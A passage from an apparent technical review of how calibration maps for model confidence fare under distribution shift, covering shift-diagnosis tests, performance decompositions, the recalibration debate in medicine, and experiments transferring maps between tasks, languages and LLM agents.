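A change in the facts about the country is only one reason a reweighted source can fail to match the target. Afrin and Shihab list three others: the source may lack some of the target's inputs, the model used to estimate the weights may be wrong, or the sample may be too small. In this example, the source has 1,000 answers about the country with an output of 0.9. If they all concern tourist visas and the new questions concern work visas, the developer cannot use the comparison to tell whether concept shift has occurred. The developer should also check that the assistant's version and the staff's marking rules are the same as before. If the questions are similar and nothing else has changed, concept shift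 is the likely explanation, and reading the 36 wrong answers may be enough to find the new entry rule.

### Formal tests for each part of the distribution

*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* turns this kind of comparison into a set of tests called DetectShift. It tests five hypotheses, each of which states that one distribution is the same in the source and target:

1. inputs and outcomes together, P(X, Y)
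2. inputs, P(X)
3. outcomes, P(Y)
4. inputs within each outcome, P(X | Y)
5. outcomes given the input, P(Y | X)

Rejecting the fourth hypothesis refutes label shift, and rejecting the fifth refutes covariate shift. If we replace the input with the confidence score and the label with correctness, the fifth hypothesis becomes the condition for a calibration map to transfer.

DetectShift measures every change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each target example, take the logarithm of how much more common it is in the target than in the source. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the target, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The total divergence splits in two ways:

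KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y | X) = KL(Y) + KL(X | Y)

To estimate the divergences for X, for Y and for both together, the developer trains classifiers to tell source examples from target examples. Subtraction gives the other two. The clinic example from the previous section shows what labels add. There, covariate shift and label shift predicted the same share of patients with coughs, but their divergences are different:

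| Divergence | If covariate shift | If label shift |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Y given X | 0 | 0.126 |
| Y | 0.024 | 0.193 |
| X given Y | 0.043 | 0 |

Without labels, the developer can estimate only the first row, which is the same for both.

An estimated divergence is rarely exactly zero, so each test compares it with what chance would produce. For the first three hypotheses, DetectShift shuffles the source and target tags many times and recalculates the estimate each time. For the fourth, it shuffles the tags only among examples with the same outcome. These four tests keep the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen level. For the fifth, DetectShift fits a model of P(Y | X) and replaces the target's outcomes with random draws from it. If the model is inaccurate, which is likely when labels are few, the rate of false alarms can exceed that level. All five tests assume that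 the source covers the target.

### Splitting a loss of performance

A statistically significant test result does not show how much a shift hurt a model's performance. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) therefore splits the change in a model's average loss, such as its error rate, into three parts. In the paper's opening example, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland.

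They compare outcomes only on inputs that both settings share. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of an input in the source and target, its frequency in the shared distribution is proportional to

p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is large only for inputs that are common in both. The method moves from the source inputs to the shared ones with the source's outcomes, then switches to the target's outcomes, and finally moves to the target inputs. In the travel example, with topic as the input, the shared distribution is 53% baggage and 47% visas:

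| Inputs | Outcomes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 75.0% |
| Shared | Source | 72.0% |
| Shared | Target | 65.6% |
| Target | Target | 59.8% |

The change in outcomes accounts for 6.4 of the 15.2 points lost, and the two changes in inputs account for 3.0 and 5.8. These amounts depend partly on the distribution used for the comparison. On the target's mix of topics, the change in outcomes accounts for 8.9 points, because visa questions are more common there. This comparison is possible only when the source covers the whole target. Cai and colleagues report that their conclusions changed little when they defined the shared distribution in other ways.

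The input can be any feature or the outcome itself. If it is the outcome, the method measures the effect of label shift. If the loss is the error rate, the method explains a fall in accuracy, not an increase in calibration error. Squared error is more useful for a calibration map, but it also depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) attributes a change in performance to individual variables, with confidence intervals for each one's contribution. For a model that predicts hospital readmission, the method could show which diagnoses account for a loss of accuracy. The paper also covers the case where the risk after the shift depends only on the old predicted risk and a few baseline variables, such as age. If that explains most of the change, the developer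 can repair the model with a calibration map, or one map for each baseline group. If it doesn't, the relation between some other variable and the outcome has changed, and no map that uses only the old prediction can fully correct for it.

The usual definition of concept shift compares source and target outcome probabilities at the same input, so it can't be applied to target inputs that the source lacks. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, instead match each target input with nearby source inputs. They use optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto the other with the smallest average distance. That distance measures covariate shift, and the average difference between outcome probabilities in matched pairs measures concept shift.

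Chen and Xia's estimate of concept shift compares single outcomes, which makes it misleading when the outcome is whether an answer is correct. Suppose every answer has a 0.7 chance of being right in both settings. There is no concept shift, but in a random matched pair, one answer is right and the other wrong with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The estimate would therefore be about 0.42 when the true value is zero. Chen and Xia prove that this bias is never negative, that it vanishes when the input determines the outcome, and that the unpredictability of the outcomes limits its size. For a confidence map, where correctness is often uncertain, the bias could easily exceed the shift.

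### What the accuracy gap misses

Many developers look only at the difference between source and target accuracy. This gap gives a lower bound on calibration error, but only together with two other quantities. Let π be the accuracy in a setting and μ the map's average output there. Since calibration error is never smaller than the gap between accuracy and average output,

target calibration error ≥ | π_target − μ_target |

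The difference on the right is the sum of three changes:

π_target − μ_target = (π_target − π_source) + (π_source − μ_source) + (μ_source − μ_target)

The second and third terms can cancel the first, but by no more than their own size. Afrin and Shihab conclude that

target calibration error ≥ | π_target − π_source | − | π_source − μ_source | − | μ_target − μ_source |

In the travel example, accuracy fell by 0.152 while the average output fell by only 0.03, from 0.75 to 0.72, so calibration error is at least 0.122. In the sample it is exactly 0.122, because the map is overconfident at every score.

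The accuracy gap between source and target doesn't determine whether a map transfers. When model B moved to harder questions in the first section, its accuracy fell by 17 points, but the map's average output fell by the same amount and the map was still right. When the true rates at scores of 1/4 and 3/4 were swapped in that section, the map failed although accuracy stayed the same. A gap of zero is therefore compatible with a calibration error of either 0 or 1/2.

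Afrin and Shihab turn the bound into a test that can prove a map has failed but can't prove that it has transferred. The test replaces each quantity with its sample average and subtracts a margin for sampling error. For one map and 95% confidence, the margin in the travel example is 0.18, which is more than 0.122, so the test can't certify any calibration error, even though the direct comparison at 0.9 clearly shows one. In simulations where nearly every map had an error above 0.10, the test detected none of the failures with 256 target labels and only 13% of them with 1,024.

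### Which map to refit

With 500 target labels, the developer can also refit the map. Each of the following corrections takes the old map's output as its input, and the table shows the fit that minimises log loss:

| Correction | 0.9 becomes | 0.7 becomes | 0.5 becomes | Average gap from observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Offset of −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
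| Temperature of 2.4 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Platt scaling | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Binning | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0 |

An offset repairs a change that shifts all the log-odds by the same amount, such as label shift in correctness. A temperature repairs scores that are too extreme, or not extreme enough, on both sides of 0.5. Platt scaling can do both, and binning can follow any curve. A temperature works well here because most of the calibration error was at 0.9.

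The gap of zero for binning is an illusion, since binning copies the observed rates together with their sampling errors. If a family of maps contains the true curve, the typical sampling error is roughly

√(k·v/n)

where k is the number of parameters or bins, n is the number of labels, and v is the average of p(1−p) over the true rates p. With v = 0.2 and 100 labels, this is 0.045 for an offset or a temperature, 0.063 for Platt scaling and 0.14 for ten bins. The wrong simple map, on the other hand, has an error that more labels can't remove. The offset would still be wrong by about 0.08 in the travel example if the company marked a million answers.

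Two health studies show both sides of this trade-off. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, adjusting both an offset and a slope generally repaired calibration better than adjusting an offset alone. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, refitting the whole prediction model on 250 labels from each new survey lowered the median AUROC by about 0.04 in all four surveys and increased the Brier score. Those 250 labels typically included only 19 to 27 suicide attempts, so for rare outcomes a sample can be much less informative than its total number of labels suggests.

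None of these maps can repair the cause of the failure. Platt scaling gives every answer with an old output of 0.9 a probability of 0.72, although 92% of those about baggage are right and only 10% of those about the country with the new entry rule are. A map that uses only the score can be right on average, but the diagnosis is needed to identify which answers to distrust.

### How the number of labels affects the error

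Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, analyse binning in more detail. They define the risk of a map g as its average squared distance from the reliability function, and prove that it has two parts:

E[(g(S) − P(C=1 | S))²] = calibration risk + sharpness risk

Calibration risk is the squared difference between the map's output and the true rate at that output. Sharpness risk is the information lost by merging scores with different true rates. With B bins and n labels, calibration risk is at most of order B/n, because each bin has fewer labels as B grows. If the true rate rises smoothly with the score, sharpness risk is at most of order 1/B². Ignoring constants and logarithms, the sum

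B/n + 1/B²

is smallest when 1/n = 2/B³, so the best number of bins grows in proportion to n^(1/3). The risk then shrinks like n^(−2/3). A method with a fixed family of maps can achieve a faster rate of about 1/n, but only if the family contains the true curve.

When label shift holds, the developer can fit the bins on plentiful source labels and use the target labels only to estimate the new base rate for the odds correction, as Sun and colleagues do. To reduce the risk by a factor of 100, this method needs about 100 times as many target labels, while binning the target data from scratch needs about 1,000 times as many.

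They tested this in a simulation where the base rate fell from 50% to 10%, with 1,000 source labels and 100 target labels:

| Map | Calibration risk | Sharpness risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source bins, no correction | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Bins fitted only on target labels | 0.002 | 0.049 |
| Source bins with odds correction | 0.0002 | 0.003 |

Binning the 100 target labels gave fairly good calibration, but the few wide bins discarded most of the information in the scores. The odds correction kept the finer source bins and had by far the lowest total risk. The simulation satisfied label shift by design. In the travel example, the odds correction would give roughly the same results as the single offset, and more target labels would not help.

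Estimating a separate quantity for each class takes many more labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return a set of plausible classes instead of a single one. For examples of each class, the set must include that class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Each class needs its own threshold for entering the set, and without assumptions about the shift, only target labels can determine the right one.

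With K classes, estimating all the thresholds to within ε takes on the order of ε^(−2)·log K labels per class, or K times as many in total. Halving ε quadruples the number of labels needed. The log K factor arises because all the thresholds must be within ε at once, and Han and colleagues prove that no method with a fixed number of labels per class can avoid it in the worst case.

Below a certain number of labels, their procedure can't give a useful threshold at all and must include the class in every set. For coverage 1 − α and confidence 1 − δ, the minimum number per class is

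ln(δ/(2K)) / ln(1 − α), rounded up

With 90% coverage, 95% confidence and ten classes, this is 57 labels per class. If the labels come from a random sample, it takes about 5,700 of them on average to get 57 from a class that makes up 1% of the target. A developer who fits separate calibration maps for rare groups also has to label many examples to get enough from each group, and can reduce that number by choosing which examples to label.

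### When only the new base rate is known

Sometimes the developer knows the target's base rate but has no individual labels. Tasche studies this problem in credit risk. A bank has a model that predicts each borrower's probability of default and an estimate of what fraction of current borrowers will default, but it won't know which ones for years. The bank wants to adjust the probabilities so that their average over current borrowers equals the estimate.

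More than one correction meets this requirement. In the travel example, suppose the developer knew only that target accuracy was 59.8%. Multiplying every output by 0.83 gives probabilities of 0.75, 0.58 and 0.42. The offset of −0.65 gives 0.82, 0.55 and 0.34. The developer could also give every answer a probability of 0.598. All three corrections produce the right average, so choosing between them requires an assumption about the type of shift.

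Tasche suggests also requiring that AUROC stay the same as in the source. Two requirements are enough to determine a map with two parameters, such as Platt scaling, when a solution exists. The developer calculates the target's AUROC from the adjusted probabilities, without labels. Tasche argues that an unchanged AUROC is plausible because the base rate doesn't affect it. But in the travel example AUROC fell by 0.10, so this requirement would have produced the wrong map.

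To compare the options, Tasche applied eight methods to an invented portfolio with 17 credit grades, where the default rate rises from 1% to 5%. These are four of them:

| Method | Average probability | Implied AUROC | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply probabilities, with a cap at 1 | 0.050 | 0.950 | 0.132 |
| Odds correction for label shift | 0.060 | 0.930 | 0.160 |
| Odds correction refitted to match the base rate | 0.050 | 0.932 | 0.142 |
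| Offset and slope that keep AUROC | 0.050 | 0.803 | 0.192 |

The odds correction for label shift missed the 5% target because no mix of the source's defaulters and non-defaulters could produce the new distribution of grades. As the previous section explained, this mismatch rules out label shift, even though the last method kept AUROC the same.

The square root in the last column stands in for the formulas for how much capital a bank must hold, which also rise steeply at low probabilities and then flatten. The methods that increased AUROC gave a lower average, so they could lead a bank to hold too little capital. Keeping AUROC unchanged is therefore the more cautious choice here, but we can't tell which probabilities are right because the invented target has no individual outcomes.

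### The dispute over routine recalibration

Medical researchers disagree about whether to recalibrate a model as soon as it proves miscalibrated. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to adjusting a model without considering why its probabilities are wrong. In their example, a model developed at Hospital A predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds the model miscalibrated and recalibrates it on its own patients. The model was miscalibrated because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently.

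The better version therefore depends on facts that aren't in the calibration data. If most hospitals grade tumours as A does, the original model is better for them. If both approaches are common, the better version for each hospital is the one that matches its own grading. If Hospital B is about to adopt A's approach, the original is better even for B's own patients, whose data produced the recalibrated version.

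Swaminathan and colleagues also question the common advice to adapt models to "local needs", because nobody has defined how large a locality should be. They suggest that patients in London probably differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, so a separate validation study at each would be impractical. Knowing the cause of a shift can make a separate study unnecessary. Research studies record any family history of prostate cancer, while ordinary clinical records tend to mention only serious cases. A recorded family history therefore predicts more risk in clinical records than in research data, wherever doctors keep records this way.

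Other researchers treat local recalibration as routine. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Coronary Heart Disease Risk*, a review of models for people with diabetes, recommends it as the rule because treatments and patients change over time. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* describes how a hospital could fit Platt scaling on six to twelve months of its own admissions, check the slope and intercept every quarter, and refit when they drift too far. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, advise considering recalibration whenever it could meaningfully improve decisions.

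Automatic monitoring makes this routine easier. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) presents a chart that compares how well the predicted probabilities fit incoming outcomes with and without a specified offset and slope adjustment. The chart accumulates evidence that the adjustment is needed and raises an alarm when that evidence crosses a limit. The chart needs only predictions and outcomes, so it works for any model, but it can't identify the cause of an alarm.

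Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration once someone has investigated the cause, so the two sides are closer than the title *Against reflexive recalibration* suggests. They also admit that the necessary expertise and data may be missing. Their examples show how hard the investigation can be. They list one model of heart and metabolic disease twice, attributing its overestimates once to the wider use of statins and blood pressure drugs and once to a different definition of the disease. These explanations call for different responses, and a calibration curve can't distinguish them. *Learning from drops*, a review of cancer blood tests, takes the middle position that the extent of an update should depend on the type of failure and the amount of data.

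If the travel company waits to recalibrate until it finds the new entry rule, the average calibration error stays at 0.12 in the meantime, whereas Platt scaling would reduce it to about 0.01. But once the company corrects the assistant's information about that country, answers with an old output of 0.9 should again be right about 87% of the time, and the Platt map will still give them 0.72. A developer who recalibrates before finding the cause should therefore keep the original map and label a new sample after any correction.

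## How have calibration maps for language models fared on new tasks?

When a developer moves a calibration map from one benchmark to another, the topic, format and difficulty of the questions all change together, so the developer can't tell the type of shift from the result alone. To get around this, Afrin and Shihab tested maps on shifts of known type, which they created from the records of their judge models, and also moved the same kinds of map between real tasks.

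The study used eight tasks: mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions, reading comprehension, two sets of yes-or-no questions, dialogue summaries, programming problems and questions that invite common misconceptions. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 40 items from each task, and the judges scored its answers. Eight tasks form 56 ordered pairs of source and target, so the eight main judges gave 448 transfers. Repeating the work with answers from Llama-3.2-1B gave another 448, and five stronger judges added 280, for a total of 1,176.

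### Shifts of known type

For each artificial shift, they drew 200 source answers and 2,000 target answers, 30 times for each of 12 judges. The table shows average Brier scores on the target, where lower is better:

| Shift | Source-fitted Platt map | Estimated correction | Exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate, map too narrow | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Covariate, mild | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
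| Label | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Concept | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

The corrections are importance weights, except under label shift, where they adjust the odds for the new base rate.

In the first row, the true rate of correct answers was 0.75 for scores below the median and 0.25 for scores above it. High scores were common in the source and low scores in the target. Afrin and Shihab didn't allow their Platt maps to have a negative slope, so no map could follow this drop. The map fitted to the source gave most target answers far too little confidence. Weighting raised it to a suitable average level, but the Brier score was still slightly worse than the 0.25 that comes from always predicting 0.5.

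Under the mild covariate shift, the map already fitted well, and weighting made no difference. Both covariate shifts changed only how often each score occurred, so they test whether weighting helps when a map is too narrow, but not when the mix of inputs at a given score changes, as with the type A and type B questions.

The exact correction worked well under label shift. EM, which estimated the new base rate from unlabelled scores, achieved about a third of that improvement. Nothing helped under concept shift.

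### Transfers between eight tasks

For the real transfers, each map was fitted on 24 labelled source answers and tested on 24 target answers. Another 16 labelled target answers were available for fitting a map directly on the target. The table gives results for the 448 main transfers. A transfer counts as worse if the mapped scores have a higher Brier score on the target than the raw scores.

| Map | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
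|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 0.414 | – |
| Temperature, from one source task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature, from all seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 0.362 | 34% |
| Beta calibration | 0.368 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.336 | 33% |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | 0.362 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with EM correction | 0.437 | 49% |
| Temperature, from 16 target labels | 0.243 | 9% |
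| Platt scaling, from 16 target labels | 0.278 | 12% |

Beta calibration extends Platt scaling with a third parameter. Most maps improved on the raw scores, which were very poor. Always predicting 0.5 would have scored 0.25, and on average only the temperature fitted to target labels did better, by a small margin.

Importance weighting changed nothing because the source and target questions shared very few words. The EM correction was the only method that made the average worse. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the natural shifts are not label shift. They may well be right, but EM had only 16 unlabelled target scores and a source map fitted to 24 answers, so it might have failed even under label shift. AUROC changed by 0.117 on average between source and target, roughly what chance alone would produce with so few answers.

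The pattern was similar for Llama-3.2-1B's answers. Source-fitted temperature scaling made 8% of transfers worse, Platt scaling 24% and the EM correction 59%. Temperature scaling with 16 target labels made only 5% of transfers worse.

A calibration map fitted on another task did more harm when the judge was better to begin with. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an average raw Brier score of 0.299. Platt scaling fitted on another task raised it to 0.317 and made 55% of transfers worse, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 target labels lowered it to 0.181. The strongest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, started at 0.232. A map from another task raised its score to 0.284, while one fitted on 16 target labels lowered it to 0.180 and made no transfer worse. The results for the strongest judge come from a single model, so they only suggest that better judges gain less from maps fitted on other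 tasks.

### Why temperature scaling did less harm

Temperature scaling, which has one parameter, did less harm than the more flexible maps. The number of parameters can't fully explain this, because Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression differ greatly in flexibility, yet each made about a third of transfers worse.

These three maps can all learn the source's overall accuracy and carry it to the target. Suppose half of a judge's scores are 0.1 and half are 0.9, with no relation to correctness. If 90% of the source answers are correct, Platt scaling learns to output 0.9 for every answer. If only 30% of the target answers are correct, its Brier score there is

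0.3 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.57

Temperature scaling can't map these scores to the source's accuracy, because it treats 0.1 and 0.9 symmetrically. Its best fit is a very high temperature, which turns both into 0.5 and gives a Brier score of 0.25 on any target. This protection is lost if all the scores are on the same side of 0.5. For example, if every score were 0.95, a temperature could lower them all to 0.9, which would be as wrong on the target as Platt scaling.

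Small samples also favour simple maps. With 24 labels, the typical sampling error is about 0.09 for a map with one parameter and 0.13 for a map with two, by the formula in the previous section. This helps explain why temperature scaling also beat Platt scaling when both used 16 labels from the target itself.

The order of the maps can reverse when there are more labels and no shift. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared four maps on three question-answering datasets, fitting them on 30% of each dataset and testing them on the rest. For confidence from token probabilities, the average calibration error was 0.262 without a map, 0.102 with temperature scaling, 0.090 with isotonic regression or histogram binning, and 0.085 with Platt scaling. Temperature scaling was also the worst of the four maps for the two other kinds of confidence they tested.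 The restriction that prevents temperature scaling from fitting the source's accuracy also prevents it from correcting the average confidence when that correction would be right.

The choice of map can also affect decisions. If a system accepts every answer with a confidence of at least 0.5, Platt scaling can change which answers it accepts, while temperature scaling cannot because it never moves a score across 0.5. When Afrin and Shihab fitted a Platt map on the other seven tasks and applied this rule, the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and their measure of decision cost rose.

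### Predicting which transfers will fail

Across the main transfers, the difference in accuracy between source and target correlated only weakly with the change in Brier score from Platt scaling, so it would be a poor warning that a map might not transfer. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and for answers from Llama-3.2-1B it was 0.09. Using the same target labels both to measure the accuracy difference and to test the map inflated the correlation to 0.44.

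The error of the raw scores on the 16 labelled target answers predicted more reliably how badly a transferred map would do, and it worked for both sets of answers. With so few labels, the formal test based on the accuracy gap could not have detected any failure, because its allowance for sampling error was about 2.7 and an accuracy gap can't exceed 1. Reducing each sample's basic error term to 0.05 would take 1,266 labels per task. The same 16 labels were enough to fit the best map in the table.

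These results rest on only 40 items per task, so individual transfers are noisy, and the 448 transfers reuse the same 64 combinations of judge and task. Ten ways of dividing the items gave similar rankings of the methods. The questions were all in English, and the judges were all small open models except Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old.

### Maps moved between question-answering datasets

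Yeh and colleagues also applied Platt maps fitted on one of their three datasets to another, with much better results. The datasets were MMLU (multiple-choice questions), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (short answers from memory). Five open models answered the questions. They measured confidence by token probabilities, by how confident an answer's wording sounded to a panel of three of these models, or by how many of 20 sampled answers had the same meaning.

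Calibration error fell for every pair of datasets and every kind of confidence, by between 12% and 62% on average. These figures don't isolate the map's effect, because after applying it the researchers had a language model rewrite each answer with a suitable phrase, such as "probably", and measured how confident the rewritten answer sounded. In five of the 18 transfers, a map from another dataset reduced the error more than a map from the same dataset. A map fitted to a dataset's own labels should be hard to beat on that dataset, so the rewriting may account for some of the differences.

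The MMLU results also contain an inconsistency. The percentage and absolute reductions imply an initial error of about 0.18 when the map came from SQuAD 2.0 and 0.33 when it came from TruthfulQA. The error before calibration shouldn't depend on which map is then applied, so the large gains reported for maps from TruthfulQA to MMLU are uncertain.

The borrowed maps probably succeeded mainly because the models were overconfident on all three datasets. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 5 to 36 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the kind of confidence. When a model is overconfident, a map that lowers its confidence will usually help, even if it lowers it by the wrong amount. Yeh and colleagues found that a borrowed map did about as well as a dataset's own when the two datasets had similar overconfidence, and tended to do worse as the difference grew. They did not test a dataset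 on which the models were underconfident, where lowering confidence would have made calibration worse.

We can't tell from this design which type of shift occurred. The model and the map stayed the same, but the questions came from different collections in different formats, so almost none of the target inputs appeared in the source. Accuracy also ranged from 49% on TruthfulQA to 72% on MMLU.

### Languages and mathematics problems

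Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found both successes and a clear failure. They fitted isotonic maps without correctness labels by sampling two answers to each question from the model and recording whether the two agreed. The map estimates how often answers with a given score agree with another sample. If agreement is about as common as correctness at each map output, the map is also calibrated for correctness.

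They tested three kinds of change. Some maps moved between groups of languages in PolyMath, a collection of mathematics problems from which they used eight languages. Others moved between PolyMath and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or among three question-answering datasets. The table shows average calibration errors for correctness:

| Change | Raw token probabilities | With isotonic map | Learned score with isotonic map | Agreement among 100 samples |
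|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.045 |
| Mathematics dataset | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 | 0.035 |
| Question-answering dataset | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 | 0.141 |

The isotonic map reduced the error across languages and question-answering datasets but increased it between the mathematics datasets. Without a shift, its error on mathematics was only 0.045.

The last column uses the agreement rate among 100 sampled answers directly as the confidence. On the mathematics problems, this rate was close to the true rate of correct answers, so the map's error there must arise mainly in predicting agreement from token probability. Zollo and colleagues likewise suggest that this relationship differs between datasets. On the question-answering datasets, agreement had an error of 0.141, so much of the map's remaining error there may come from answers that were consistent but wrong.

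The learned score came from a small model that predicted agreement from the language model's internal representation of the question and answer. It separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did, and its map had a lower error under every change. This fits the condition for covariate shift, since a score that captures more of what determines correctness leaves less variation among inputs with the same score. However, the experiment doesn't establish that the shifts were covariate shifts. Even for languages, where the subject stayed the same, the target contained only languages missing from the source.

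### A safety classifier for Polish text

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, report that temperature scaling transfers to new text while Platt scaling and isotonic regression do not. Their experiments don't support this comparison, because the maps had different training data.

Their classifier flags Polish texts for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime or self-harm. The target was 520 prompts that mostly ask an AI system for help with something harmful. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful texts that receive the right flag.

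Górski and colleagues fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on source data, which raised F1 from 0.178 to about 0.22. For temperature scaling, they used a different version of the classifier and 172 labelled prompts from the target. On the other 348 prompts, F1 was 0.493 with raw scores, 0.603 with a new threshold for each category, and 0.699 with new temperatures as well. When they fitted the temperatures and thresholds on data like the source instead, F1 on the target was 0.496, almost the same as with raw scores.

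Even the improvement from 0.603 to 0.699 isn't evidence of better calibration. Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so a threshold on the raw scores can flag the same texts. The extra gain must come from the threshold search. The target dataset also had almost no harmless text, and 97% of its prompts counted as crime. The thresholds fitted to it flagged every harmless text in another dataset as crime.

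Their data rule out pure label shift, even though crime was far more common in the target than in the training data. Under pure label shift, the scores of crime texts would keep the same distribution, but in an earlier version of the classifier, the average score for these texts fell from 0.83 on source data to 0.19 on the target. The new style of the texts is a likely cause of the drop, since most of the training texts were statements and the target prompts were instructions.

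### Thresholds for deciding when to answer

Some systems don't report a probability and instead compare a score with a threshold to decide whether to answer. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, compute the score from the model's probability for its chosen option. They choose the threshold from labelled examples so that, with 95% confidence, at most 10% of the answers given are wrong.

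A confidence threshold for accepting answers can fail even when a calibration map would transfer. Salem and colleagues divided the ARC-Challenge science questions into easy, medium and hard thirds, and raised the share of hard questions to half. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the old threshold exceeded the 10% error limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% without a shift. Because they had defined difficulty by the model's own score, the shift changed how often each score occurred but not the rate of correct answers at each score, so a correct calibration map would have stayed correct. The threshold failed because it limits the average error rate over all accepted answers, and more of these now had scores close to the threshold. Using another model's score to define difficulty reduced the failure rate to 31%. Separate thresholds for each level of difficulty kept it at 2% or below in both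 cases.

Thresholds also transferred poorly from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to ARC-Challenge. With the MMLU-Pro threshold, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 29% of the ARC questions, compared with 70% when Salem and colleagues calibrated on ARC itself. Qwen3-4B and another small model, Gemma-3-4B, answered none. In this kind of failure, a system is too cautious and withholds answers it could safely give.

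Target labels corrected Llama's threshold, but the method needs at least 29 of them. With 25 labels, Llama answered no questions, because even 25 correct answers out of 25 leave the upper bound on the error rate above 10% at this level of confidence. With 50 labels it answered 28% of the questions, and with 500 it answered 70%.

Salem and colleagues also report that thresholds don't transfer from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, both datasets of open-ended questions. The system answered no TriviaQA questions with the threshold from Natural Questions, but it also answered none after calibration on up to 500 TriviaQA labels. The models may have been too inaccurate on TriviaQA, or their scores too uninformative, for any threshold to meet the 10% limit. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a threshold would transfer between datasets where one can meet that limit.

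### From one agent or model to another

The experiments so far changed the questions and kept the same model. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, changes the model instead. In the data, ten AI agents each attempt the same 500 programming tasks. A separate predictor reads an agent's steps so far and estimates the probabilities of success and failure, each with its own Platt map. An evaluator can save money by stopping a run once either probability reaches 0.95. Cao trained the predictor on nine agents and applied it to the tenth.

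Across all ten agents, the average probability at the stopping point exceeded the true rate by 0.019 for predicted successes and 0.106 for predicted failures. Cao then corrected the odds for each agent's true success rate, as one would under label shift. This reduced the gap for failures to 0.042, so differences in success rates seem to explain most of that gap.

But one agent accounts for almost all of this reduction. In the data, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at every task used to test the predictor, so all 25 predictions that it would fail were wrong. For the other nine agents, the failure gap was about 0.042 before any correction. The correction also left most of the largest other errors in place. The predictor overestimated GPT-5 mini's chance of success by 0.186 before the correction and 0.142 after it. For failures by Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was 0.111 before and 0.105 after.

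To check whether these errors came from differences in training, Cao left out two agents at a time and applied the same predictor to both. The median difference between the two agents' errors was small, at 0.018 for success and 0.039 for failure. However, the predictor overestimated GPT-5 mini's chance of success in all nine comparisons with enough data, by a median of 0.138, and Claude Opus 4.6's chance of failure in all eight, by a median of 0.111. A map can therefore work for most new agents and still be seriously wrong for a particular one.

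Neither error clearly recurred on a second benchmark. The predictor's confidence there was never high enough to predict success for GPT-5 mini, and the error for Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet Cao's criteria for persistence.

The design keeps the tasks and tests fixed, so the change must come from the agents. It can't show whether GPT-5 mini produced a different mix of runs (covariate shift) or whether runs that looked the same to the predictor succeeded less often (concept shift). The study also covers only probabilities high enough to stop a run, which were at least 0.90 even with the lowest threshold Cao tried, so it doesn't show how well the maps worked at lower values.

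Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, provide weak evidence that models may share a similar relationship between confidence and correctness. They measured how likely a model was to pick the right next token at each level of confidence, defined as its highest next-token probability. Accuracy rose with confidence at every model size, and larger models were highly confident more often. If models differed only in how often they produced each confidence score, and were equally accurate at any given score, a calibration map could transfer between them. But they measured whether models picked the right token within a known solution, which is different from reaching the right final answer, and they did not test a map transferred between models.

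For stated confidence in whole answers, Shen's measurements point the other way, since models with very different accuracies stated similar levels of confidence.

### Changes of prompt, model version and marking rule

Salem and colleagues provide a direct test of a prompt change. They chose a threshold for Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge with an ordinary prompt, then applied it after rewording the prompt in two ways:

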